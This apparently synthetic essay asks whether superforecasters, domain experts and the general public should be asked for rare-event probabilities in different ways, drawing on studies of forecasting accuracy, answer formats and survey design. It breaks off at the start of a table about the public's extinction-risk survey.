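# Should superforecasters, domain experts and the general public be asked for probabilities in different ways?

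## The three groups and what it means to ask them differently

Probability elicitation means asking people how likely an event is and recording their answers as numbers. Researchers and governments use it when an event is too rare to have left a usable statistical record. In such cases, the way the question is asked can greatly change the answer. When researchers asked the same sample of the public about human extinction by 2100 in a different way, the probability it gave was several hundred thousand times lower. Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which ran the survey, describes this result in the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). He adds that nobody yet knows how to elicit forecasts well when probabilities are low.

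Here, a rare event is one with a probability of around 1% or less over the period in question. To estimate that probability, one can ask people with a record of accurate forecasting, people who know the subject, or ordinary people. It is not yet known whether the same way of asking works best for all three.

### Who the groups are

A superforecaster is a person who stood out for accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions that resolved within about a year. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for people who finished in the top 2% for accuracy in any year of a tournament run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services. It also includes strong performers on the public site Good Judgment Open whom the company that runs the site later added to its list of superforecasters. The panel, known as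 LEAP, is an FRI survey that has asked all three groups about AI roughly every month since June 2025. The researchers invited 67 superforecasters through that company, and the panel has 60.

Domain experts are people a study selects for their knowledge of the subject, regardless of their forecasting record. No top-2% rule exists for them, so each study decides who counts. Murphy and colleagues chose the people policymakers would be most inclined to consult about AI: highly cited computer scientists, economists who study technology, technical staff at AI companies and researchers at policy institutes. They started with a sampling frame of about 4,000 names and added people whom the invitees recommended. Of these, 339 completed at least one of the first three surveys. About 28% of participants had ties to effective altruism, a movement with a strong interest in catastrophic risk, compared with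 14% of invitees, and 8% worked at a leading AI lab, compared with 18% of invitees. Reweighting the answers to match the original pool left the headline results unchanged.

Expertise is also limited to a subject. A nuclear specialist answering a question about AI is a well-educated outsider, which is why the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares superforecasters with experts on questions within the experts' own fields. The word "expert" can also mean a skilled forecaster. The "expert forecasters" in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) are ten people whom the forecasting platform Metaculus hired for their past results, and they are far closer to superforecasters than to domain experts.

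The general public means survey respondents whom researchers did not choose for expertise or forecasting record. They usually come from paid online platforms such as Prolific, where FRI recruited its extinction sample, and they are rarely representative of the population. For LEAP, Murphy and colleagues invited about 2,600 people who had been highly engaged in earlier FRI projects, some of which lasted weeks, and then sought out Republicans over 50 and people with no education beyond high school. They weighted the resulting 1,400 respondents to match the US population on age, gender, ethnicity, income, education and party, but these weights cannot correct for respondents being unusually willing to take long surveys.

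The groups overlap. Karger is an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and has also been a superforecaster, so a survey about inflation could count him in either group. Researchers need a rule for classifying such people before they see any answers, because with 60 superforecasters, reassigning a few people is enough to shift a group's median.

Willingness to take part narrows each group further, in different ways. When Karger was recruiting for FRI's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, three superforecasters told him they would rather not spend time on risks they considered negligible, so the superforecasters who did take part may have been more worried than the rest. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the tournament, in which specialists and superforecasters were asked to debate their forecasts for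 four months. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, against 19% of the superforecasters, and suspected that the experts who stayed were unusually open to unorthodox ideas. Nobody has tested that suspicion, but the dropout figures alone mean that the experts who finish a long study are a different set of people from those who started it.

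### The parts of an elicitation protocol

An elicitation protocol is everything about how a study obtains a probability. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, which sets out the difficulties of such studies, has separate chapters on crafting questions, rewarding explanations and honest reports, recruiting and motivating participants, picking elicitation tools and scoring rules, and preparing people for the task. When the aim is to compare groups, these are the parts a designer can hold fixed or vary:

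- the wording of the question, including its resolution criteria, which state what will count as the event having happened;
- the answer format, meaning the form in which a respondent states the probability: a percentage, "1 in X", or a year by which the event has a given chance of having occurred;
- examples and background data, among them comparison events, which are events of known probability, such as death by lightning, that help people place small numbers;
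- training in probability or in forecasting;
- the time respondents have, or choose to spend;
- rewards, which may be a flat fee, a prize for accuracy or both;
- discussion with other respondents, if any;
- the rule for combining individual answers into one figure, such as taking the median.

Even a seemingly cosmetic change in wording can count as a change of protocol. A question about a future technology can fix the year and ask for a probability ("how likely is it by 2034?") or fix the probability and ask for a year ("by when is there a 50% chance?"). A perfectly consistent respondent would answer both from the same probability curve. The answers AI specialists gave in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) differed between the two versions on every prediction question, so the survey team averaged them.

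Even a study that puts identical questions to everyone may be running several protocols at once. LEAP gives all its respondents the same resolution criteria and the same historical data, and it offers prizes for accuracy. Time and basic pay vary a good deal between the groups:

| LEAP group | Respondents | Median minutes per survey | Flat pay per survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 60 | 90 | $83.33 |
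| Domain experts | 339 | 44 | $166.67 |
| General public | 1,400 | 29 | $8 |

In LEAP, the public did half an hour's work and the superforecasters an hour and a half's, so any gap between their forecasts may partly reflect the difference in time. Murphy and colleagues partly checked for this by splitting the public sample by accuracy in other studies, where careless respondents would presumably have scored badly. Neither half consistently expected faster AI progress than the other. Carelessness is therefore a less likely explanation for the public's lower expectations, but we still don't know what the same people would have said after 90 minutes.

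### Calibration and the Brier score

To compare ways of asking, a researcher needs to measure how good the answers are. One such measure is calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. A forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 80% of the days to which she gives an 80% chance of rain, and the same holds for her other probabilities.

The Brier score takes the squared difference between each stated probability and the outcome and averages it over all the questions. With N questions, stated probabilities pᵢ, and outcomes oᵢ that equal 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

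Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

A lower Brier score is better, and 0 is perfect. Suppose it rains on half of all days in a town. One forecaster says 50% every morning. She is perfectly calibrated, but she is off by 0.5 every day, so her score is 0.25. Her colleague says 80% on half the mornings and 20% on the rest. It rains on 80% of the first group of days and 20% of the second, so he is perfectly calibrated too. His squared error is 0.04 on four days out of five and 0.64 on the fifth, which averages to 0.16. His score is better because he is better at telling wet days from dry ones, which calibration alone doesn't measure. The ten Metaculus professionals scored 0.0225 on their main set of questions, the same as someone who gives 85% to everything that then happens and 15% to everything that doesn't.

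For rare events, the score barely differs between a forecast of 1 in 1,000 and one of 1 in 1,000,000, so the example below uses factors of ten to measure error instead.

### What would justify asking differently

In May and June 2026 the LEAP panel estimated the probability that AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert said 62%, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%. People who believe different things should give different numbers, even under a protocol that works equally well for everybody. The gap between the groups is therefore not evidence that the public misunderstood the question or that any group needs a different protocol.

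In the extinction survey, the group stayed the same but the format changed, and the answers fell sharply. This shows that the format matters, but without independent evidence about the true probability, we can't tell which answers are more accurate. The lower answers are an improvement only if the earlier ones were too high and the new ones aren't further below the truth than the earlier ones were above it. Anyone who already thought the earlier figure absurdly high will feel that the new format has corrected a bias, but the survey alone can't establish that.

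Separate protocols would be justified if changing the protocol affected accuracy differently in one group than in another (an interaction). As an invented example, suppose the true chance of some event is 1 in 1,000.

| Invented example | Answer as a percentage | Error | Answer as "1 in X" | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General public | 5% | 1.7 orders of magnitude too high | 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 orders too low |
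| Superforecasters | 0.2% | 0.3 too high | 1 in 1,500 | about 0.2 too low |

The public's answer of 5% is 50 times the true probability, so its error is 1.7, the base-10 logarithm of 50. The other errors are calculated the same way. Both groups gave lower numbers in the "1 in X" format, but switching to it from percentages increased the public's error by 1.3 orders of magnitude and slightly reduced the superforecasters' error. Someone who looked only at the answers would miss this difference and might recommend the format, or warn against it, for both groups. In this case, the designer should ask the public in percentages and the superforecasters in "1 in X".

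If the true probability were 1 in 1,000,000 and every answer in the table stayed the same, the public's "1 in X" answer would be exactly right and its percentage answer 4.7 orders of magnitude too high. The superforecasters would be 3.3 orders too high in percentages and 2.8 in "1 in X". There would still be an interaction, since "1 in X" helps the public far more, but it would now be the better format for both groups. Because an answer format takes so little effort to change, using separate formats makes sense only if the ranking of the formats reverses between groups, however large the interaction is. With a component that takes more time, such as an hour of training, the size of the interaction alone can justify treating the groups differently: if training helps the public a great deal and superforecasters hardly at all, it makes sense to train only the public.

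Which format is more accurate also depends on how error is measured. In the original example, the public's answer of 5% is 4.9 percentage points from the truth, while its answer of 1 in 1,000,000 is only 0.1 points away. Measured this way, "1 in X" is more accurate for both groups and the reversal disappears. Karger thinks the choice of measure depends on the use, because a tenfold difference in probability makes a tenfold difference to the expected damage in a cost-benefit calculation, while a government that wants a risk below some fixed level, say 5%, cares about percentage points. For events with a probability of 1% or less, cost-benefit calculations are the more common use, so orders of magnitude are the natural unit. Researchers should still commit to a measure before they have results.

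Two existing designs show that researchers can already run part of the necessary test. Zhu, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, recruited 1,147 people online and had them forecast continuous quantities by stating either probabilities or quantiles (values that the outcome has a given chance of falling below). Each participant answered the same two sets of questions in the first and fifth surveys with the formats swapped, so the researchers could compare each person's answers across formats. However, all the participants belonged to one broad group, so the design can't show whether the effect of format differs between groups.

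*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) asked both AI researchers and members of the public when an AI system with subjective experience would exist, using both the fixed-year and the fixed-probability versions. Nobody can score those forecasts yet, but the survey also asked people to guess each group's median answer, which can be checked. In the fixed-year version, the typical AI researcher guessed that the public's median was 50% when it was 30%, and the typical member of the public guessed 50% for the researchers when it was 25%. In the fixed-probability version, the typical guesses were 2040 and 2035, when the true median was 2050 in both cases. In both formats, then, each group tended to overestimate how soon the other expected such a system, although a few very late guesses pull the averages the other way. It remains unclear whether either format was better for either group, because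 there is no obvious way to compare an error of 20 percentage points with an error of ten years.

A full test would put both formats to all three groups, on questions with known answers, and convert every answer to a common unit. The obstacle is that there are few superforecasters. If 60 of them took part, half in each format, and individual answers typically scattered by one order of magnitude, the study could estimate the format's effect on their average answer only to within about half an order of magnitude. That would be precise enough to detect harm as severe as the public's in the invented example, but far too imprecise to confirm the superforecasters' small gain. The easiest way to make the estimate more precise is to have each person answer in both formats, as Zhu and colleagues did.

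### One protocol or several

The main argument for using a single protocol is that it makes the groups' answers easier to compare. In the invented example, if everybody answers in percentages, the public's figure is 25 times that of the superforecasters. If everybody answers in "1 in X", the superforecasters' figure is nearly 700 times that of the public. If each group uses the format that suits it best, the public's figure is 75 times that of the superforecasters. A reader who sees only the last comparison cannot tell how much of the difference comes from what people believe and how much from the different formats. Using the same format for everybody removes that doubt, but the result still depends on which format is chosen, as the first two comparisons show.

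Giving all three groups the same wording also leaves less room for misunderstanding, because each extra version of a question is another that respondents could misread. Murphy and colleagues argue that when a question is vague, people with opposite views can each claim afterwards to have been right, so they give everyone detailed resolution criteria. Even so, they had to drop a question about the use of AI in school lessons because so many respondents misread it. A single protocol is also simpler to test and analyse, and the researcher doesn't have to decide which version to give to an economist who is also a superforecaster.

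However, the same question may be a different task for different people. The most obvious difference between them is numeracy, the ability to work with numbers. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* cites a 2015 finding by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and colleagues that typical forecasters tend to answer in multiples of 10%, while superforecasters work in steps of 1%. Someone who answers in multiples of 10% has to put a 1-in-1,000 risk at either zero or at least 10%. A percentage box therefore measures that person's belief less precisely than a superforecaster's, and asking everyone the same way will produce unequal errors.

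The groups also differ in their prior views. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, commenting in a personal capacity under its announcement, expected the question format to affect experts less than the public because most of the experts had already formed opinions about the risks. The employee also expected a smaller effect on superforecasters because they are more fluent in probability. Another commenter agreed about the direction but replied that the effect could still be large, since the public's answers have moved by nearly six orders of magnitude. A shift of three among superforecasters could still turn a worrying risk into a negligible one. Both commenters were guessing, but the case for separate formats depends on how much smaller the effect is among experts and superforecasters, and on whether it leaves their estimates too high or too low.

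Time is the most practical consideration. Superforecasters on the LEAP panel volunteer an hour and a half per survey, so a protocol with reading, practice questions and a written explanation suits them. Half the experts in the 2022 tournament left before the end. A member of the public earning $8 will not sit through a long course in probability, but a few comparison events take only a minute to read. A uniform protocol has to fit the least patient group, so it loses accuracy that the other groups would have been willing to provide.

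Designers can decide separately which parts of the protocol to tailor to each group. Wording and resolution criteria can be identical for everyone with almost no loss of accuracy, since all three groups need to know what they are forecasting. Format, examples and training could plausibly affect the groups differently, so researchers can ask every respondent to answer under both a common version and one made for their group. They can then use the common answers to compare the groups and the tailored answers to get the best estimate. Half of each group should see the tailored version first, because people remember the number they have just given and tend to stay near it.

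## How accurate each group has been, and what that says about whom to ask

On questions that have since resolved, superforecasters and domain experts have both usually been more accurate than the general public, and neither has consistently beaten the other. This record is the obvious guide for someone designing a study, who has to decide whom to ask before choosing a format or writing a training course. However, very few of the resolved questions concerned events as rare as the catastrophes whose probabilities such studies are meant to estimate.

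### The Good Judgment Project

The idea that some people are reliably better forecasters than others owes much to the Good Judgment Project. The psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers recruited this team of volunteers for the IARPA forecasting tournament, which began in 2011 and included about 100 to 150 questions a year about world events. The project paid forecasters $150 for meeting a minimum level of participation, regardless of their accuracy, and showed the Brier scores of the top 20 on leaderboards. According to *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014), the project was the clear winner among the competing teams.

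The project also put its most accurate members, the first superforecasters, in teams. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) gives a score of 0.146 for the combined forecasts of superforecasters, a quarter lower than the 0.195 for those of regular forecasters. Unlike the general public, the regular forecasters had volunteered for a long tournament because the subject interested them, so the gap between superforecasters and typical survey respondents is probably larger.

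Some of the people in the top 2% in any given year got there by luck. If luck were the whole explanation, their scores would have fallen back to average the next year. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) cites later work by Mellers in which the superforecasters stayed ahead for several years, so most of them must have had some skill. But some of their continued lead may have come from their teams, because after reaching the top 2% they worked with able, motivated teammates who could correct them.

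A more famous claim, which *Asking Better Questions* (2023) repeats, is that Tetlock and Mellers's volunteers beat the intelligence agencies' analysts. Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin disputed this in *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (2022). The analysts had made their forecasts in an internal prediction market, where people trade bets on events and the price serves as the group's probability. The project's best figures came from an algorithm that pooled individual forecasts and gave some people more weight. Leech and Yagudin found that the project's own prediction market had done about as well as the analysts' market. The analysts had access to classified information, so a draw would still be impressive for volunteers. But much of the apparent difference between the two groups seems to have come from how their forecasts were combined.

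### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

FRI's 2022 tournament offers a cleaner comparison, because superforecasters and experts went through the same procedure. It ran from June to October and had 169 participants, in groups of 80 and 89 (FRI's write-ups differ on which group was larger). They answered 172 questions about threats to humanity and related developments. Participants first forecast alone, then in separate teams of experts and superforecasters, and then in mixed teams. In the fourth and last stage, each team read another team's forecasts and arguments. FRI rewarded both accuracy and explanations that helped others forecast better, but the long debate changed few minds.

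By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had resolved, covering bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no difference in overall accuracy between superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, about the distance from the 50th to the 57th percentile, and could easily be due to chance. A separate sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile.

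The experts did better on questions about AI, however. The table shows the probability each group had assigned to the result that AI achieved on each of three tests and in one competition.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
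| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Superforecasters and experts both expected slower progress than occurred, but the experts gave these outcomes, on average, two and a half times the probability that the superforecasters did. For the Olympiad, the superforecasters gave a chance of about 1 in 43 and the experts about 1 in 12.

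Superforecasters were more accurate on the climate questions. In 2024, machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 10,000 tonnes of it. The median superforecaster had expected 320,000 tonnes and the median expert 600,000. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Superforecasters had expected less change than experts in both AI and climate technology, which made them less accurate on AI, where change was fast, but more accurate on climate technology, where there was little. The overall tie therefore depends on the mix of questions, and the experts might well have won if there had been more about AI and fewer about hydrogen.

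Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that assumes the current trend will continue. The first rule did well partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. Such questions favour anyone who is slow to expect change, whether or not they understand the subject.

The median of many participants' forecasts was more accurate than a typical individual's forecast by about one standard deviation, more than five times the largest accuracy gap between the groups. A designer with a limited budget therefore gains more from recruiting enough people to take a median than from choosing between superforecasters and experts.

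### Forecasts of what AI can do

Both groups also underestimated AI in later studies. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters estimated when language models would gain abilities that might help someone cause an epidemic. One of these was matching the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about how to fix laboratory experiments that have gone wrong. Most participants expected this to happen after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done it by April 2025, within months of the survey. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, while o3 scored 43.8% on the test.

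Most of the experts in that study had doctorates, and 59% of the experts had experience in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. But many of them presumably had no special expertise in the pace of AI progress. A panel of biologists therefore has only part of the expertise relevant to a study of AI and biological risk.

Experts who study AI have also underestimated how fast it would improve. The Forecasting Research Institute asked the experts on its LEAP panel to forecast AI's score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems. Their median forecast was 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one quarter's set of problems, about five years earlier than the median forecast.

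Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what had happened by October 2026. He concluded that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most and AI experts somewhat less, while the heads of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. For example, most forecasters expected that by the end of 2026, AI systems would be able to complete software tasks that take a human three hours, with an 80% success rate. AI systems reached that level in April. Todd, who had been more optimistic than most, forecast that AI would score 97% in 2030 on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics. It had already scored 94% by September 2026.

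Todd is a member of the LEAP panel and had argued in 2025 that human-level AI might arrive by 2030, so he has a stake in the result, and he chose which forecasts to discuss. But his ranking of superforecasters below experts agrees with the 2022 tournament. He also gives an example of experts doing very badly. In December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. In September 2026, OpenAI published its AI's solution to one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids. Experts chosen for their publications can therefore be wrong by decades about their own field, though LEAP's broader mix of experts may perform quite differently.

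In one recent study, though, the error was in the opposite direction, and superforecasters were the most accurate. A nonprofit called Active Site ran a randomised trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks attempting laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. One group had only internet access, and the other could also use language models. Before the results came in, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists what percentage of each group of novices would complete all three core tasks (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*).

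| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |

All three groups expected the models to help, but the models made no measurable difference. The superforecasters' median forecasts were closest to that result, the biosecurity experts' were next, and those of the virologists, who knew the most about the laboratory work, were furthest away. Across 12 questions with known answers, the 15 most accurate respondents were 10 superforecasters, five biosecurity experts and no virologists. The samples were small, and none of the differences between groups in the main forecasts was statistically significant. However, the order of the groups stayed the same in more than three quarters of Parry and colleagues' repeated random resamplings.

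The superforecasters again gave the lowest numbers, and this time low numbers were right. Taken together, the tournament and this trial may mean that superforecasters start out expecting less to happen than experts do. If so, which group is more accurate depends on how much happens, which the designer can't know in advance. Asking both groups at least shows how much the forecasts depend on that starting expectation.

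### Specialists against people outside their field

Most of these studies compare experts with superforecasters, but Gabriel Recchia, Alexandra Freeman and David Spiegelhalter compared experts with the public in *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* (2021). In April 2020 they asked 140 British experts, including epidemiologists and statisticians, and 2,086 British laypeople to predict four quantities by the end of the year, such as the number of deaths. For each, people gave a best guess and a range that they thought had a 75% chance of containing the true figure. If they were well calibrated, an average of three of their four ranges would contain the true figure. The experts averaged 1.8 and the laypeople fewer. The experts' best guesses were also more accurate, though they still badly underestimated the pandemic.

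The experts were still more accurate when Recchia and his colleagues compared them only with laypeople who scored in the top quarter on a numeracy test. At least part of the experts' advantage must therefore have come from something other than skill with numbers, most likely their knowledge of epidemics. A format that made the numbers easier for laypeople probably would not have closed the gap entirely.

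But knowledge of a subject doesn't always help. In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored forecasts that specialists and well-educated generalists made in 1988 and 1997 about the following 5, 10 and 25 years. In both years, forecasters were asked whether each of about 20 countries and groups would declare itself a nuclear power and back this up with a test explosion. In 1997, forecasters were also asked whether particular countries would lose territory to a secessionist movement or have their borders changed by force or negotiation.

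Forecasters counted as specialists if nuclear weapons or border disputes had been a large part of their professional work. Few did. The 13 forecasters in 1988 included four nuclear specialists, and the 34 in 1997 included 11 nuclear specialists and nine border specialists.

| Average Brier score over all three periods | Specialists | Generalists |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear proliferation | 0.034 | 0.057 |
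| Border changes and secession | 0.097 | 0.092 |

The nuclear specialists did clearly better than the generalists. On borders, the generalists did slightly better, but the difference could easily be chance. Tetlock and colleagues found that when nuclear specialists put the probability of a country going nuclear above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for generalists. The specialists therefore didn't score well just by predicting proliferation everywhere and so catching the few real cases. Both groups were about equally well calibrated, but the specialists did better because they were better at telling the countries that would build weapons from those that wouldn't.

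Nobody has established why expertise helped with one subject and not the other. One possibility is that specialists can follow the reactors, enriched uranium and years of work that a nuclear programme needs, while the timing of a secession or a border war depends more on sudden political events. The border questions were also harder for everyone, and as forecasts reached further ahead, errors on them grew two and a half times as fast as errors on the nuclear questions. A designer who wants to know whether specialists will help should therefore look for evidence on the particular subject, because a good record on a related one isn't enough.

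In the same data, most forecasters who gave a five-year risk of 10% or more raised it by less for longer periods than a constant risk would imply. For example, a constant risk of 20% every five years comes to 36% over ten years and 67% over 25, because the chance of escaping it is 0.8 in each period and 0.8⁵ is about 0.33. Specialist knowledge made no significant difference to how far forecasters departed from this calculation. If the risk is constant, a researcher can ask either group about a short period and calculate the risk over longer ones.

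### When the group and the procedure both change

The comparisons so far have mostly treated a difference in scores as a difference between people. That is safe only if the groups worked under similar conditions, and in many studies they did not. In *ForecastBench*, for example, Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024) built a set of forecasting questions, on topics from wars to share prices, to test AI systems. For comparison, they recruited members of the public and superforecasters to answer a random 200 of the questions.

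| ForecastBench's original human baseline | General public | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 500 | 39 |
| Questions assigned to each person | 20 | 20, with the option of more |
| Time | One-hour survey | Nine days |
| Discussion | None | From about halfway |
| Average number of forecasts per question | 49 | 8 |
| Brier score of the group's median | 0.121 | 0.096 |

The superforecasters' score was about a fifth lower than the public's, and the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. But members of the public had only three minutes to answer each question and explain their answer, while superforecasters could spend days looking things up, then read each other's reasoning and revise. The public's only advantage was having more forecasts behind each median, and going from eight forecasts to 49 improves accuracy much less than going from one to eight.

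So nobody knows how much of the gap the public would have closed with nine days and a discussion, or how much worse the superforecasters would have done in an hour. The researchers could answer part of this by scoring the forecasts they already have from superforecasters before the discussion began. That would remove the effect of discussion but leave the difference in time. To separate the effect of time from the difference between the groups, someone would have to give the long version to some of the public and the short one to some superforecasters.

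The superforecasters of the Good Judgment Project had their own teams, and the intelligence analysts had a different rule for combining forecasts. Even in the 2022 tournament, the public sample answered in a separate survey and did not take part in the months of debate. The public does poorly so often that some of the gap is surely real, and there was a gap in the COVID-19 survey even though experts and laypeople answered the same questions in the same form. But the size of the gap in any one study is weak evidence of how well ordinary people could forecast under good conditions.

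In their 2026 study of AI's economic effects, Karger and colleagues came closer to questioning every group in the same way. They gave one survey to 69 economists, 27 employees of AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. All five groups saw the same background information, historical data and resolution criteria. The survey also included checks for contradictory answers, such as probabilities that didn't add up to 100%, and the researchers invited people to correct them.

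The groups gave similar answers. For annual US economic growth in the five years to 2030, every group's median forecast was between 2.4% and 2.5%. For AI progress by 2030, the average superforecaster gave the fastest of three scenarios a 12.6% chance, the average economist 14.0% and the average member of the public 18.1%. Answers varied far more within each group than between groups.

The public and the experts may have agreed on growth because the survey showed everyone the historical figures. Growth was 2.4% at the time, and a respondent who knew nothing about economics could have arrived at the same answer by copying it. The agreement therefore doesn't establish that the public forecasts much like experts when everyone has the same materials. The groups diverged when asked about a scenario unlike the historical record. If AI advanced very fast, the median economist expected growth of 3.5%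 in the late 2040s, the public 4.5% and the AI specialists 5.3%. These forecasts will not resolve for years, so for now the study can show only how far the groups agree.

As in LEAP, pay differed between the groups. The experts received $100 an hour and the superforecasters $60, for five to ten self-reported hours. The public received a flat $30, later $40, for a survey that took eight hours on average. Unlike an hourly rate, a flat fee rewards people for finishing quickly. About 3% of the experts contacted completed the survey, compared with 29% of the public and 70% of the superforecasters. Karger and colleagues reweighted the economists by experience and region to resemble those they had invited, but this has the same limits as the weighting in LEAP.

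Anyone comparing groups should give them the same amount of time and the same form of payment, as well as the same question wording. Hourly rates can still differ, because an economist won't work for what a survey respondent earns. Where full matching is too expensive, it would help to record how long each person spent and to test a small part of each group under the other group's conditions.

### Whom to ask about events below 1%

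Almost none of this evidence concerns events with a probability below 1%. The long-range study is the closest in subject matter, but Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose kinds of change that affected between 5% and 25% of cases over 25 years. Over that period, 12% of the nuclear questions and 23% of the border questions resolved as "yes". The forecasters also had to answer in steps of 10 percentage points. When some complained that this was too coarse, the researchers told them to enter zero if the probability was closer to zero than to 10%. As a result, 65% of all answers were zero, and a zero could mean 4% or one in a million.

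The 2022 tournament did include unlikely events, but 38 questions are far too few to test forecasts of them. If all 38 had asked about unrelated events, each with a true probability of 1%, there would still be a 68% chance that none of them happened. If the true probability were 0.1%, that chance would be 96%. Seeing none of the 38 events happen would therefore favour a forecaster who said 0.1% over one who said 1% by a factor of only 1.4, despite the tenfold difference in their estimates. The most relevant forecasts are still open. The median expert in the biosecurity study put the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people at 0.3% for 2028, and one year without such an epidemic would be almost no evidence for or against that figure.

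Scoring forecasts of a single rare event can favor the group whose probabilities were further off. In 1997, Tetlock's nuclear specialists put the chance of someone using a nuclear weapon in combat at 5% within ten years and 11% within 25. The generalists said 13% and 18%. Nobody used one, so the specialists got the better average Brier score, 0.01 against 0.06. If a nuclear war had begun in the first ten years, the generalists would have scored 0.73 and the specialists 0.85. When an event doesn't happen, the lowest forecast always gets the best score, even if it was much too low. Superforecasters tend to give lower numbers than experts, so they will look better on rare catastrophes until one occurs.

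Some people nonetheless draw conclusions about catastrophes from track records. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) argues, for three reasons, that superforecasters' estimates of biological catastrophe are more likely to be right than domain experts'. In the 2022 tournament, people who gave low probabilities were better at predicting what other participants would say, while those who gave high probabilities showed signs of general pessimism. The little evidence on track records also favoured superforecasters, who had, for instance, done better than academics at estimating the range in which the effects of development programmes would fall.

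The third reason has become weaker since then. When the tournament's first questions resolved, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute also found that all the correlations between people's accuracy on those questions and their views about the risks up to 2100 were close to zero. So a good short-term record is a reason to trust someone on short-term questions, but it doesn't yet help us judge whether the high or the low estimates of long-term risk are right. The other two reasons don't depend on track records, but a person can predict other people's opinions well and still share their mistakes.

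There may be a better test for biological risk. *The Returns to Science* cites a 2014 report by Gary Ackerman in which biosecurity experts and futurists gave probabilities of biological attacks by various groups between 2013 and 2022. That period is over, so researchers can compare the forecasts with what happened. But without superforecasters' answers to the same questions, this would show only how accurate the experts were.

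So a designer who wants an estimate of a rare catastrophe has good reason to ask both superforecasters and domain experts. There is no good reason yet to discard either group's answer. The experts should cover every subject the question involves, including AI if the danger depends on what AI can do. If the two groups' medians differ by a factor of ten, the designer should report both, because a single blended figure would hide that nobody knows which group is more accurate.

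The public has been less accurate than the other groups in almost every scored comparison. The main exception is AI progress, where Todd found that superforecasters had done about as badly. Adding the public's answers is therefore unlikely to improve an estimate, but governments and researchers may also want to know how large a risk voters believe they face. The right protocol for that purpose is the one that records people's existing beliefs most faithfully. Long training or days of discussion might make people's forecasts more accurate, but would also change the beliefs that the survey is meant to measure.

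## Choosing an answer scale for the general public

When researchers survey the public to learn what people already believe about a rare catastrophe, the answer scale can make a very large difference to the result, although it should make little. The best-known example is the public survey that FRI ran alongside its 2022 tournament.

### The tournament's public survey

FRI put some of the tournament's questions to 912 people. According to a post by Bridget Williams and FRI, they were college graduates, largely from the UK and the US, so they were better educated than the public as a whole. Answering in percentages, they gave a median probability of 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI, both between the superforecasters' medians and the experts'. In the interview published by Rodriguez and Harris, Karger said he first wondered what the tournament had added, since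 random people on the internet had given such similar answers.

The researchers then surveyed the same sample again with a different version of the questions. They first showed people the probabilities of ten events, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). They then asked people to estimate each risk by filling in the X in "1 in X".

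| Median probability by 2100 | As a percentage | As "1 in X", after ten comparison events | Percentage answer divided by "1 in X" answer |
|---|---|---|---|
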